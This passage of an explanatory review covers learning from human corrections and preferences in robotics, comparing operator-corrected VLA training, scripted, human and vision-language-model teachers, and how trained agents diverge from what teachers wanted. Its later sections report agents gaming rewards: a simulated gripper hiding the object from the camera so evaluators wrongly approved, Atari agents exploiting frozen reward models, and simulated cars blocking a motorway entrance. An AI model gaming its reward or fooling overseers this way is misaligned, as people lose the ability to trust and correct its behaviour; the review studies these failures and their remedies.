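OHP-RL clearly leads only with the ball, since a gap of 2 points on the sandbag means little. HIL-SERL's scores of 36 and 16 percent are far below the perfect scores in its own paper. The tasks were different, and a team with a competing method ran the tests, but the results still suggest that HIL-SERL's near-perfect results do not extend to every task.

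OHP-RL still needed the task reward alongside interventions. When Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning from the method, success with the bell fell from 100 to 34 percent. Success fell to 76 percent when they fixed β at 0.5 everywhere, so where the preference applied also mattered.

In a further test, the operator gave less helpful corrections, moving the arm somewhere safe instead of back to a good position for moving the sandbag. The success rate fell from 66 to 30 percent with SiLRI and from 68 to 52 percent with OHP-RL. This is good evidence for treating a correction as "better than what the robot was doing" when the operator mainly wants to avoid damage.

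### Correcting large pretrained models

The robots in the last two sections started out almost unable to do their task. A vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, has already learned from many tasks and often from many robots. It is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), improving such models by reinforcement learning after deployment has only recently become practical at scale.

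An influential example comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper named after the model it introduces, describe a method called RECAP. After pretraining and demonstrations of the target task, it repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
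2. A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long.
3. The program uses these predictions to mark each action as having a positive or negative advantage, and trains the model on all of them with the mark as part of its input. In use, the model always receives the positive mark, so it produces the kind of action that went with it.

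The advantage here measures whether the robot made faster progress than expected. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The prediction fell by 100 in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the second prediction is 980, the advantage is −30. The program sets a threshold so that typically about 40 percent of the robot's new data counts as positive. It marks every human correction as positive without checking its advantage.

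The table shows how much data the robots collected and how their successes per hour changed. The starting point is the same model after pretraining and demonstrations, so the gains come from what happened afterwards.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | Up by about 50% |
| Folding many kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
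| Assembling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | About doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

The rate of failure also roughly halved on the mixed laundry and espresso tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

The model improved on the T-shirt task without any corrections, and this is the only task that separates their effect from that of the rest of the training. Amin and colleagues explain that corrections had become hard to give because the robot was nearly as fast as its expert operator. The larger gains on the other tasks do not prove that corrections helped more, since those tasks were harder and left more room for improvement. A proper test would be to train the model on the espresso task with and without the 429 corrected attempts.

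Another experiment doesn't clearly provide such evidence. The robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 percent of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it's unclear what the corrections contributed.

The learning method also mattered. Training the model on the same T-shirt data and human labels with two other methods led to far fewer successes per hour than training it with RECAP.

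Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's shorter account, explains why corrections alone are not enough. A robot may pick up the espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and only later struggle to insert it. An operator who takes over during the insertion shows how to recover, but the mistake was in the earlier grasp. The value function can identify that mistake because the predicted time to success rises as soon as the grasp goes wrong.

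### A small learner on top of a large model

Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of data. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the VLA unchanged during practice and trains two small networks to adjust its movements. An extra component first learns to compress the VLA's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. One small network estimates Q-values from this token. The other changes the VLA's proposed movement to raise the Q-value, with a penalty for straying far from the proposal. The robot's attempts and the operator's interventions go into one memory, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure.

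On four tasks that need great precision, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable, the robot became up to three times as fast at the hardest part after practicing for minutes to a few hours. Its success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. On some tasks it became faster than people steering it remotely, a speed it could not have learned by imitating them.

In September 2026, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, from the robotics company AgiBot, refined the use of corrections. They argue that a correction can be reliable for some parts of a movement and arbitrary for others. BEE therefore learns to predict how a person would correct each joint and how much such corrections vary. It then limits the average of

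(difference from the predicted correction / typical variation)²

across the joints and other controls. Suppose operators correct the wrist consistently, to within 1 degree, while their corrections to the elbow vary by 10 degrees. If the policy differs from the predicted correction by 2 degrees in both, the wrist contributes 4 and the elbow only 0.04. The robot has to follow the person closely at the wrist but can find its own way of moving the elbow.

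The table's first results column is for a VLA after pretraining and demonstrations. DSRL adds reinforcement learning without corrections, while RLT (Xu and colleagues' method) and BEE also use corrections. All three methods had the same amount of practice data.

| Task | Before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% |
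| Aligning a cloth on a frame | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% |

Pretraining and demonstrations were nearly sufficient for the charger but useless for the snack packet. DSRL, which practiced without corrections, raised the average by only about 3 points. This suggests that corrections mattered, although DSRL also differs from the other methods in how it learns. RLT did worse with the charger than the model it started from, and needed about three times as much data to reach 97 percent. Since RLT also used corrections, BEE's advantage must come from how it used them.

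Zhao and colleagues also report that BEE needed fewer interventions than RLT on the three real tasks, although the intervention rate on the cloth task was still 65 percent. The cloth task also had a more detailed reward that scored progress from camera images, so its result is partly due to reward design.

### How far to trust the operator

RECAP marks every correction as good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule because corrections show the robot how to recover. The rule is reasonable when an expert steers two simple arms, but less so with humanoids, whose operators need time to adapt after taking over. *ROVE* uses learned values to separate the useful recovery from the stray movements in recordings of such corrections.

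The same problem affects the robot's own recordings. *HELP* (2026) warns that training on unedited attempts can teach a model to repeat avoidable failures, while discarding every imperfect attempt loses good examples of recovery. Its method divides attempts into segments so operators can spend their time intervening instead of cleaning data.

Other systems use corrections differently. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) pairs each failed movement with a correction from the same situation and trains the model to prefer the correction, without any reward or value function. HACO did badly without a task reward, but it had to learn nearly everything from interventions, while this model had already learned from pretraining and demonstrations. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) uses interventions to adjust the reward. On six real tasks, this reduced human effort by 28 percent compared with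 strong alternatives.

Human effort still limits all these methods. Someone has to watch the robot, take over in time and often reset the scene, and *HIL-UMI* (2026) notes that this work is hard to spread across many people and places because it requires a physical robot. One response is to share operators between robots. *Value as Memory* (2026) describes fleet systems that assign operators to robots or request help only when a robot needs it, and newer systems that combine experience and corrections from many robots and tasks. A correction on one robot can then improve the policy that all of them use.

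## Can a scripted or AI teacher stand in for a person?

In many of the experiments described so far, a program gave the feedback, because researchers need far more answers than people can easily supply. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran PEBBLE on each task with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 answers to set the question budgets for their tests in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person would need 25 to 42 hours for the largest budget alone. A script also answers the same way every time, so researchers can compare methods on equal terms, and they can set its error rate to see how much bad labels matter.

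### What a script leaves out

A script answers a preference query by adding up the known reward over each segment and choosing the segment with the larger total. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, also uses the imperfect teachers from *B-Pref*.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) names three differences between its scripted teacher and a person. The script gave exact totals, whereas people find it easier to compare or to say "good" or "bad". It also labelled more of the data than a person could, and it made no mistakes. The paper then added random mistakes to make the script more realistic.

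Scripted teachers usually make random mistakes, which are the easiest kind to correct. If a teacher is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently on each answer, the majority of five answers to the same question is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A teacher with a false belief repeats the same mistake, so asking again doesn't remove it. The usual scripts also don't get tired or raise their standards as the agent improves. A script built from one solved policy rejects other good solutions, which is why Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers taught Pac-Man better than their script did.

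A script also ignores anything that its reward function omits. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, show two clips of a four-legged robot in a maze. In one, the robot is closer to the goal but has flipped over. The script chose that clip, and the human teacher chose the other. The script's choices often differed from the human teachers' choices on every task. However, the human teachers were the researchers themselves, and their written instructions told them to mark down robots that had fallen or were walking abnormally, so the study's design produced some of these differences.

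### The same method with both kinds of label

The most direct test is to train the same method twice, once on scripted labels and once on human labels. In the studies below, the policy learned from existing recordings instead of by acting in the environment, so the teachers never saw the agent they were training. These studies therefore don't test what happens when a teacher reacts to the learner.

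Kim and colleagues compared three reward models. The simplest scores each step by itself, a recurrent network also uses earlier steps, and a transformer uses them and learns how much each step matters to the preference judgment. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used about 100 paid crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on simulated walking and running tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

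| Study | Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Each step by itself | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Recurrent | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Each step by itself | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

In both studies, the reward model that did best on scripted labels did not do best on human labels. This is plausibly because a script that adds up rewards gives exactly the answers that the simplest model assumes people give, so tests on scripted labels can't show how much that assumption hurts performance on human labels.

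The evidence for a change in ranking is weaker than the averages suggest, though. In Kim and colleagues' study, it comes almost entirely from two datasets of a hopping robot, where scores often varied by 30 points or more between runs. Yuan and colleagues' figures come from three runs per dataset with TD3BC, one of three learning algorithms. With another, IQL, the simple model led by about 4 points on both scripted and human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also found that the effect of label type depended on the algorithm. One of its comparison methods did much worse on scripted labels than on human ones, while another, which differed only in the learning algorithm, scored about the same on both.

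Human labels sometimes gave better results than scripted ones. In Yuan and colleagues' three driving tasks, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for those trained on scripted labels, mostly because of an 18-point lead in left turns. Crowd labels also did better in all five Atari games, though only barely in three. Unlike a typical crowd, these workers saw five examples with explanations, and the researchers discarded labels from anyone who disagreed too often with a set of expert answers. In a trial on the left-turn task, this procedure brought agreement with the experts to 98 percent.

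Luu, Kim and colleagues reported a smaller difference between scripted and human labels in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). Their method uses only ten labelled pairs of clips per dataset. A network trained on videos measures how closely other clips resemble the labelled ones, and the method uses these matches to label thousands more pairs. Over seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the gap came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Without it, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9.

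On the four robot-arm tasks in this study, labels from four people without a robotics background worked as well as the script's, with average scores of 67.2 and 67.6. These tasks take no expertise to judge, since anyone can see whether a drawer is open. The labels for the walking tasks came from Kim and colleagues, who had agreed to prefer a steady gait over a longer distance. But the walking score is the benchmark's own reward, which also produces the scripted labels, so a robot that walks a little more slowly and steadily, as its teachers wished, loses points. The drop to 90.8 may reflect worse teaching, a different goal, or the small number of labels.

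Results on an eighth dataset conflict, so the comparison remains unsettled. Luu and colleagues used human labels for this dataset, one of the hopping ones, because even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective with every method they tried. But all three of Kim and colleagues' reward models had done better on it with scripted labels than with human ones.

### When the rules match the test

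A script can also use rules instead of a reward function. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a space with six moving pedestrians. Its script always ranks a segment without a collision above one with a collision. If both or neither have a collision, it ranks the one that makes more progress towards the goal higher. Time spent dangerously close to pedestrians only changes how strong the preference is. The segment with more progress gets a label of about 0.7, which can fall to 0.62 if that segment was much riskier but never reaches 0.5, so even a small gain in progress always outweighs coming too close to people.

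| Learning algorithm | Success with rule-based labels | Success with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| CQL | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| TD3BC | 90.6% | 62.2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the subjectivity of human annotators. But the test measured collisions, arrivals and travel time, which are almost what the rules score. With TD3BC, the robot trained on human labels collided slightly less often (7.0 percent against 7.4), and most of its failures were timeouts, which occurred in 30.8 percent of the tests. It may have learned to be too cautious, or the annotators may have cared more about distance from pedestrians than about speed. The researchers would have to survey the pedestrians to learn which robot behaves better in a crowd.

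### A model that looks at pictures

A script needs a known reward or explicit rules, which are missing in the tasks where human feedback is most useful. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and replies in words, needs only a description of the task. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), by Wang, Sun and colleagues, introduced a way to use such a model as the teacher. The training loop is the same as with human answers, but the program makes two requests to the model for each label. The first gives it two images and the goal in words, and asks it to describe the images and compare how well each achieves the goal. The second asks it to turn its answer into a label.

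Wang and colleagues used the same template for every task and changed only the goal. A single image can't show how an object moved, so *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the judge the first, middle and last frame of each segment. *VLP* (2025) instead trains a model specifically to compare robot videos against an instruction, and reports that the model can also judge tasks and instructions outside its training data.

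The original method makes two requests for every pair, so comparing all ten pairs among five images takes 20 requests. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the model rank several candidates together, and a ranking of five images gives a preference for all ten pairs.

### SPEAR: ask only what the judge can answer

Vision-language models often give no preference between two images that look alike. Wu, Liu and colleagues measured this in five models, using pairs of frames from one demonstration of each task. Frames that were further apart showed more visible progress on the task.

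| Frames between the two images | Judge declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The judges were very accurate at recognizing obvious progress but not much better than chance at judging small differences. Frames from a demonstration are a fairly easy test, because the judges don't have to compare two attempts that went wrong in different ways.

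Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, use this pattern to choose questions. A small network learns from the judge's past responses to predict whether it will answer a new question. The score of a pair is

probability of an answer × information gain

Suppose one pair would yield 0.9 bits of information but the judge has only a 20 percent chance of answering, while another would yield 0.5 bits with an 80 percent chance. Multiplying bits by probability gives scores of 0.18 and 0.40, so the program selects the second pair. It also spreads each batch over different kinds of situation to avoid near-duplicates.

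Wu and colleagues also reworded the questions. With the original template, the judge tended to favour the image it saw second and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. SPEAR has the judge describe each image separately before comparing them.

SPEAR begins with a rough reward to avoid early questions about aimless movement. The vision-language model writes this reward as a program, based on measurable quantities such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. Once the reward stops rising, the agent switches to the reward model learned from comparisons. After that, it occasionally follows a random policy to keep exploring.

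The tests used six Meta-World tasks with a simulated robot arm, and each method had five runs. The program requested 40 comparisons every 10,000 steps. Text2Reward used only a reward written by a model, while PEBBLE learned from a script with access to the true reward. The table shows success rates at the end of training.

| Task | SPEAR | RL-VLM-F | Text2Reward | PEBBLE with a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
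| Open a drawer | 86.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 10.0% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| Press a button from above | 67.0% | 17.9% | 53.7% | 41.2% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 95.1% | 75.4% | 8.9% | 91.0% |
| Close a door | 100% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 73.0% |
| Open a window | 84.9% | 69.2% | 87.7% | 5.3% |
| Average | 88.9% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 51.4% |

PEBBLE had neither the starting reward nor SPEAR's way of exploring, so SPEAR's lead over it does not mean that an AI judge gives better labels than the true reward. Further tests on the drawer suggest that both the exploration and the choice of questions matter. Success at the end of training was 14 percent with random questions, 21 percent when the program considered only information gain, 70 percent when it considered only whether the judge would answer, and 81 percent when it considered both. The last two results overlap given the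 spread between runs. The answers in these tests came from a script that imitated the vision-language models' errors and refusals, which saved computing time.

Information gain did badly on its own because the calculation assumed a teacher who always answers. The same rule had worked well in Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, where the model of the teacher was realistic.

Wu and colleagues also measured the cost of reaching 30 percent success on the drawer, this time without the starting reward.

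| | SPEAR | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 960 | 1,640 |
| Questions the judge declined | 29.6% | 55.5% |
| Usable answers | 676 | 729 |
| Seconds per question | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Total hours | 9.1 | 13.6 |

Both methods needed about 700 usable answers, so nearly all the saving came from avoiding refusals. The AI judge was also slow, so it saved human attention but not time. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, a person could have answered SPEAR's 960 questions in 48 to 80 minutes. A hosted model can be faster, and Ghosh and colleagues give about 5 seconds per question for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

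SPEAR also learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball on a real robot arm. A smaller model supplied the 500 to 720 comparisons used for each task. The paper reports how long training took to converge but gives no success rates for the real robot. A person had to put the object back after every episode, about 360 times for the drawer.

### Whose wishes does the judge know?

SPEAR's judge gets the person's wishes only through the written task description. That is enough for "open the drawer". For "bring me the coffee", a vision-language model's training data may well cover the risk of spilling coffee on a laptop, but nothing in the description indicates that this person is nervous about hot drinks and wants the cup to stay half a metre away. Two people who write the same sentence get the same reward function. The person could add the half metre to the description, but then they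 would be specifying the reward by hand, which learning from feedback was meant to avoid.

Some systems therefore combine AI and human feedback. *Preference VLM* (2025) found that AI labels alone were too unreliable to match human feedback. Filtering out suspicious labels made the results worse, because the filter relied on a reward model trained on the same bad labels. It worked better to have people label selected cases and to use this limited feedback to adapt the AI judge. The adapted judge then needed 75 percent less new human feedback on similar tasks.

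ROVED, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, uses a small, fast model that scores each image by how well it matches the task description. The model labels a pair in under 0.009 seconds, and the program then checks how likely that label is according to the current reward model:

- If the label is reasonably likely, the program keeps it.
- If the reward model gives it a probability below 0.1 percent, the program reverses it.
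- In between, the pair may go to a more reliable teacher, either a person or a large model, as far as the budget allows.

The lower boundary is fixed at 0.1 percent, but the upper one, above which the program keeps a label, moves during training. If the upper boundary is at 20 percent, for example, the program keeps a label whose probability is 40 percent and may ask about one whose probability is 5 percent. The answers are also used to retrain the fast model.

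On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80 percent fewer answers from the reliable teacher. After learning to open a door, ROVED learned to open a drawer with 2,500 answers, while PEBBLE used 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues do not report that people gave the answers in these main experiments, so the savings in human effort are still a projection.

Sending uncertain cases to a person works best when the judge is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If the fast model and the reward model both confidently rate passing close to the nervous coffee drinker as good, the program keeps that label and no person checks it. ROVED reduces this risk by training both models on 250 reliable answers at the start, but those answers may not cover this situation. Having people also check a random sample of the confident cases would expose some of these errors. This would require more answers,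 though perhaps not too many, since a version of ROVED that chose all its questions at random still performed reasonably well.

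## Does the trained agent do what its teacher wanted?

A reward model learns to predict a teacher's answers about behaviour the teacher has seen. The agent then looks for the behaviour the model scores highest, which no teacher may have judged. A model that predicts the answers well can therefore still train the agent to do something the teacher didn't want.

### Correct labels, wrong reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons per task, which a script labelled using the true reward. For each task, they trained some agents on the learned reward and others on the true reward.

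| Simulated robot task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents did maximise the learned reward. In the feeding task, they collected an average of 277 points of it, while agents trained on the true reward would have collected 124.

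Nearly all the recorded feeding attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. A spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth might count as +20, and one 20 centimetres behind it as −20. The rule "smaller is better" then ranks almost every recorded attempt correctly but gives the highest score to a spoon behind the person's head.

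The reaching arm folded up and spun because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak check because those comparisons show the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. In tests with imperfect teachers, some models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5 percent. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising behaviour unlike the training data, but the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too and performed worse.

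### What the camera hides

The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators could not see how far the gripper was from the object, so they approved of this behavior, and the reward model correctly learned what they approved of.

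More labels from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. People can make this kind of fix only after they notice the problem.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They then stopped updating the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

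The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score fell, because the agents had found behaviour for which the model predicted too much reward. Part of the problem was the timing of predicted rewards. Placing a reward slightly too early or too late hardly affects the total for a 1.7-second clip, but an agent may be able to collect that reward without completing the event that should earn it.

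Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of the reward model in the original runs, where labelling continued during training. Once an agent uses a loophole often, the loophole appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down, and the reward model changes. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when labels were noisy. Human annotators labelled new clips only about every six hours, so an exploit could continue for hours before anyone marked it down. This is harmless in Atari, but a physical robot could break something in that time.

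Continued labelling also can't correct a bias in the labels. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive.

Even correct new labels may not be enough to make the agent do what its teacher wanted. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues added scripted labels for ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. The reward model still predicted comparisons accurately, but the agent still performed poorly.

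### Different rewards, same answers

Sometimes the teacher's answers fit several rewards equally well. Suppose the coffee arm's reward depends on two features, its clearance from the laptop in tens of centimetres and the tilt of the cup in tens of degrees:

R = w₁ × clearance − w₂ × tilt

Every query shows two paths with the same tilt but different clearance. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the tilt terms cancel:

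R₁ − R₂ = w₁ × (clearance₁ − clearance₂)

A thousand answers could determine w₁ precisely without providing any information about w₂. In that case, a reward with weights 1 and 3 predicts the same answers as one with weights 1 and 0. Suppose the arm must then choose between a path with 40 centimetres of clearance and 20 degrees of tilt, and a path with 20 centimetres of clearance and no tilt. The first reward scores these paths −2 and 2, so the arm keeps the cup level. The second scores them 4 and 2, so the arm tilts the cup and may spill the coffee.

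An agent that chooses questions by information gain would soon stop asking about clearance alone and ask about a pair that differs in tilt, provided that tilt is among its features and such a pair is available.

Features that always change together cause a similar problem. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so the labels fitted "choose the larger one" and "choose the red one" equally well. When the researchers swapped the colours, an image-based reward model trained only on the picking task ranked 16.7 percent of pairs correctly.

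One remedy is to ask the teacher for a reason along with each choice. A language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent trajectories. Training then makes the preference depend on differences along that direction and keeps the rest of the reward about equal for both trajectories.

In a test that used measured positions instead of images and trained on two tasks together, this treatment of reasons raised accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task from 60 to 82 percent. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, accuracy reached 91.3 percent, while methods without it improved only marginally with more data. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy was 78.3 percent. But a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct. People may leave out part of their reason or give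 a wrong one, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliable reasons.

The size of a reward is also hard to learn from comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues note that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, this probably contributed to the agent's habit of shooting enemies instead of bringing divers to the surface. If a teacher makes more mistakes when two rewards are close, the error rate gives some information about their difference in size, but the agent needs many similar comparisons to detect it.

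### Keeping the written reward or replacing it

Policy shaping and learned rewards fail in different ways. In policy shaping, the agent still optimizes the environment's reward in the long run, so experience can eventually outweigh the teacher's labels. This protects against the teacher's mistakes when the reward is right, but the teacher's good advice also fades when it concerns something the reward leaves out, such as the laptop.

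A learned reward replaces the objective, so its influence does not fade in this way. An arm whose reward model penalises passing over the laptop will keep avoiding it after the teacher leaves. This helps when the written reward is missing or wrong. But if the reward model is wrong about tilt, the agent has no other reward to correct the error, and further training may only make the agent better at exploiting it.

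It is also possible to keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

R = written reward + learned correction

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects a written reward function using a person's choices between the agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Training keeps the correction close to zero where the written reward already matches the person's choice. Where they differ, training mainly lowers the score of the rejected trajectory.

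In one test, the written reward favored high average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that other cars could not merge. In this task and three others, repairing the written reward with preference comparisons worked as well as or better than learning a reward from scratch with the same budget of comparisons. The advantage was statistically significant at some stage of training in every task except traffic. The experiments used simulated preferences and three runs per method.

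An agent can also exploit the repaired reward. In a blood glucose task, training the agent on it for longer eventually made performance worse. The correction also depends on comparisons that expose the fault, so if none of them involves the laptop, the original omission remains.

### Can people tell whether an update helped?

A person who keeps giving feedback could reject bad updates if they recognise them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people recruited online. Participants guided an agent through a grid containing lava and coloured balls worth different numbers of points. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its actions, and the program then selected the pre-trained policy that best matched their corrections.

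The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent worse, and divided them into four groups:

- 69 people saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.
- 62 saw the old and new policies on the board where they had given feedback.
- 76 saw both policies on a random board.
- 73 saw both on the board where their scores differed most.

In the group without demonstrations, only 65 percent of updates improved the average score over 18 boards. When an update was harmful, people correctly preferred the old policy in 72.7 percent of cases if they saw the high-contrast board and in 42.0 percent if they saw the feedback board (p = 0.0002). The second figure is worse than guessing, but some of those people may have judged what they saw correctly, since an update can help on one board and do harm on most others.

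The feedback board was better for judging local improvement. When the update helped, people who saw that board correctly judged the update's effect there 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for the high-contrast group. They also felt the board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent, although overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. People can therefore find a display more informative even when it hides a general decline.

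By the end, the high-contrast group's agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group without demonstrations. The tests of people's choices apparently treated every judgement as independent, although each person made several. The p-values are therefore probably too small, but the gap on harmful updates is still large.

A more practical limitation is that Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the high-contrast board, which a system learning an unknown reward cannot do. Such a system could look for situations where the two policies act most differently, but those may not be the ones where the difference matters most to the person.

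### When teachers want different things

Most reward models are fitted as if all answers came from a single goal. *PrefMoE* (2026) gives an example in which four crowd workers judge the same two robot trajectories. One prefers the first, another prefers the second, a third calls them equal, and a fourth gives no label. Some of this variation is error, which methods for unreliable teachers can reduce, but people may also disagree because they want different things.

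Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a robot that runs fast and 40 prefer one that moves calmly. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gives the fast clip a total reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The agent maximises reward, so even this small difference makes it run fast all the time, and the minority has no influence on its behaviour. If the split were even, the model would give both clips the same total reward.

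*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each teacher, and its agent learned six policies that weighted the teachers differently. In the main tests, two scripted teachers had conflicting aims, such as running fast and saving energy. Agents made no progress when trained on a single reward model built from both teachers' answers, or on the average of the separate rewards. LEMUR came closest to the results of agents that knew both true rewards.

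The comparison favours LEMUR because it used the best available policy for each teacher, and the pooled and averaged methods had only one policy each. PbMORL is a fairer rival because it also has six policies. On a standard measure of how well a set of policies covers the possible trade-offs, LEMUR clearly beat PbMORL in one environment, and the two were within one standard deviation of each other in the other three.

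In Adikari and colleagues' study, two of the researchers also acted as teachers, each giving 200 answers in under half an hour. Training on one person's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low crouch. LEMUR learned a policy that balanced the two, though the researchers judged this by looking at the behaviour and did not measure how satisfied either teacher was.

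LEMUR needs to know which teacher gave each answer, but *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymous answers. The program represents each trajectory as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, and keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may like what another dislikes.

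A new user answers a few questions, and the program weights each direction by how well it predicts the answers. If the user's answers typically have a probability of 0.8 under "faster" and 0.2 under "slower", those probabilities become the weights, which leaves a net reward for speed. Kalra and colleagues report that this method predicts users' preferences better than an earlier one that needed to know who had given each answer.

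Personal rewards suit a robot with one user. For shared robots, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward for actions on which annotators disagree. This makes the agent less likely to take those actions, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail. When agents chose their own teachers in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), they showed a bias towards caution, overwhelmingly favouring cautious teachers who offered low rewards over teachers who offered much higher ones. LEMUR lets the people affected choose among its policies, but people who share a robot still have to agree on one.
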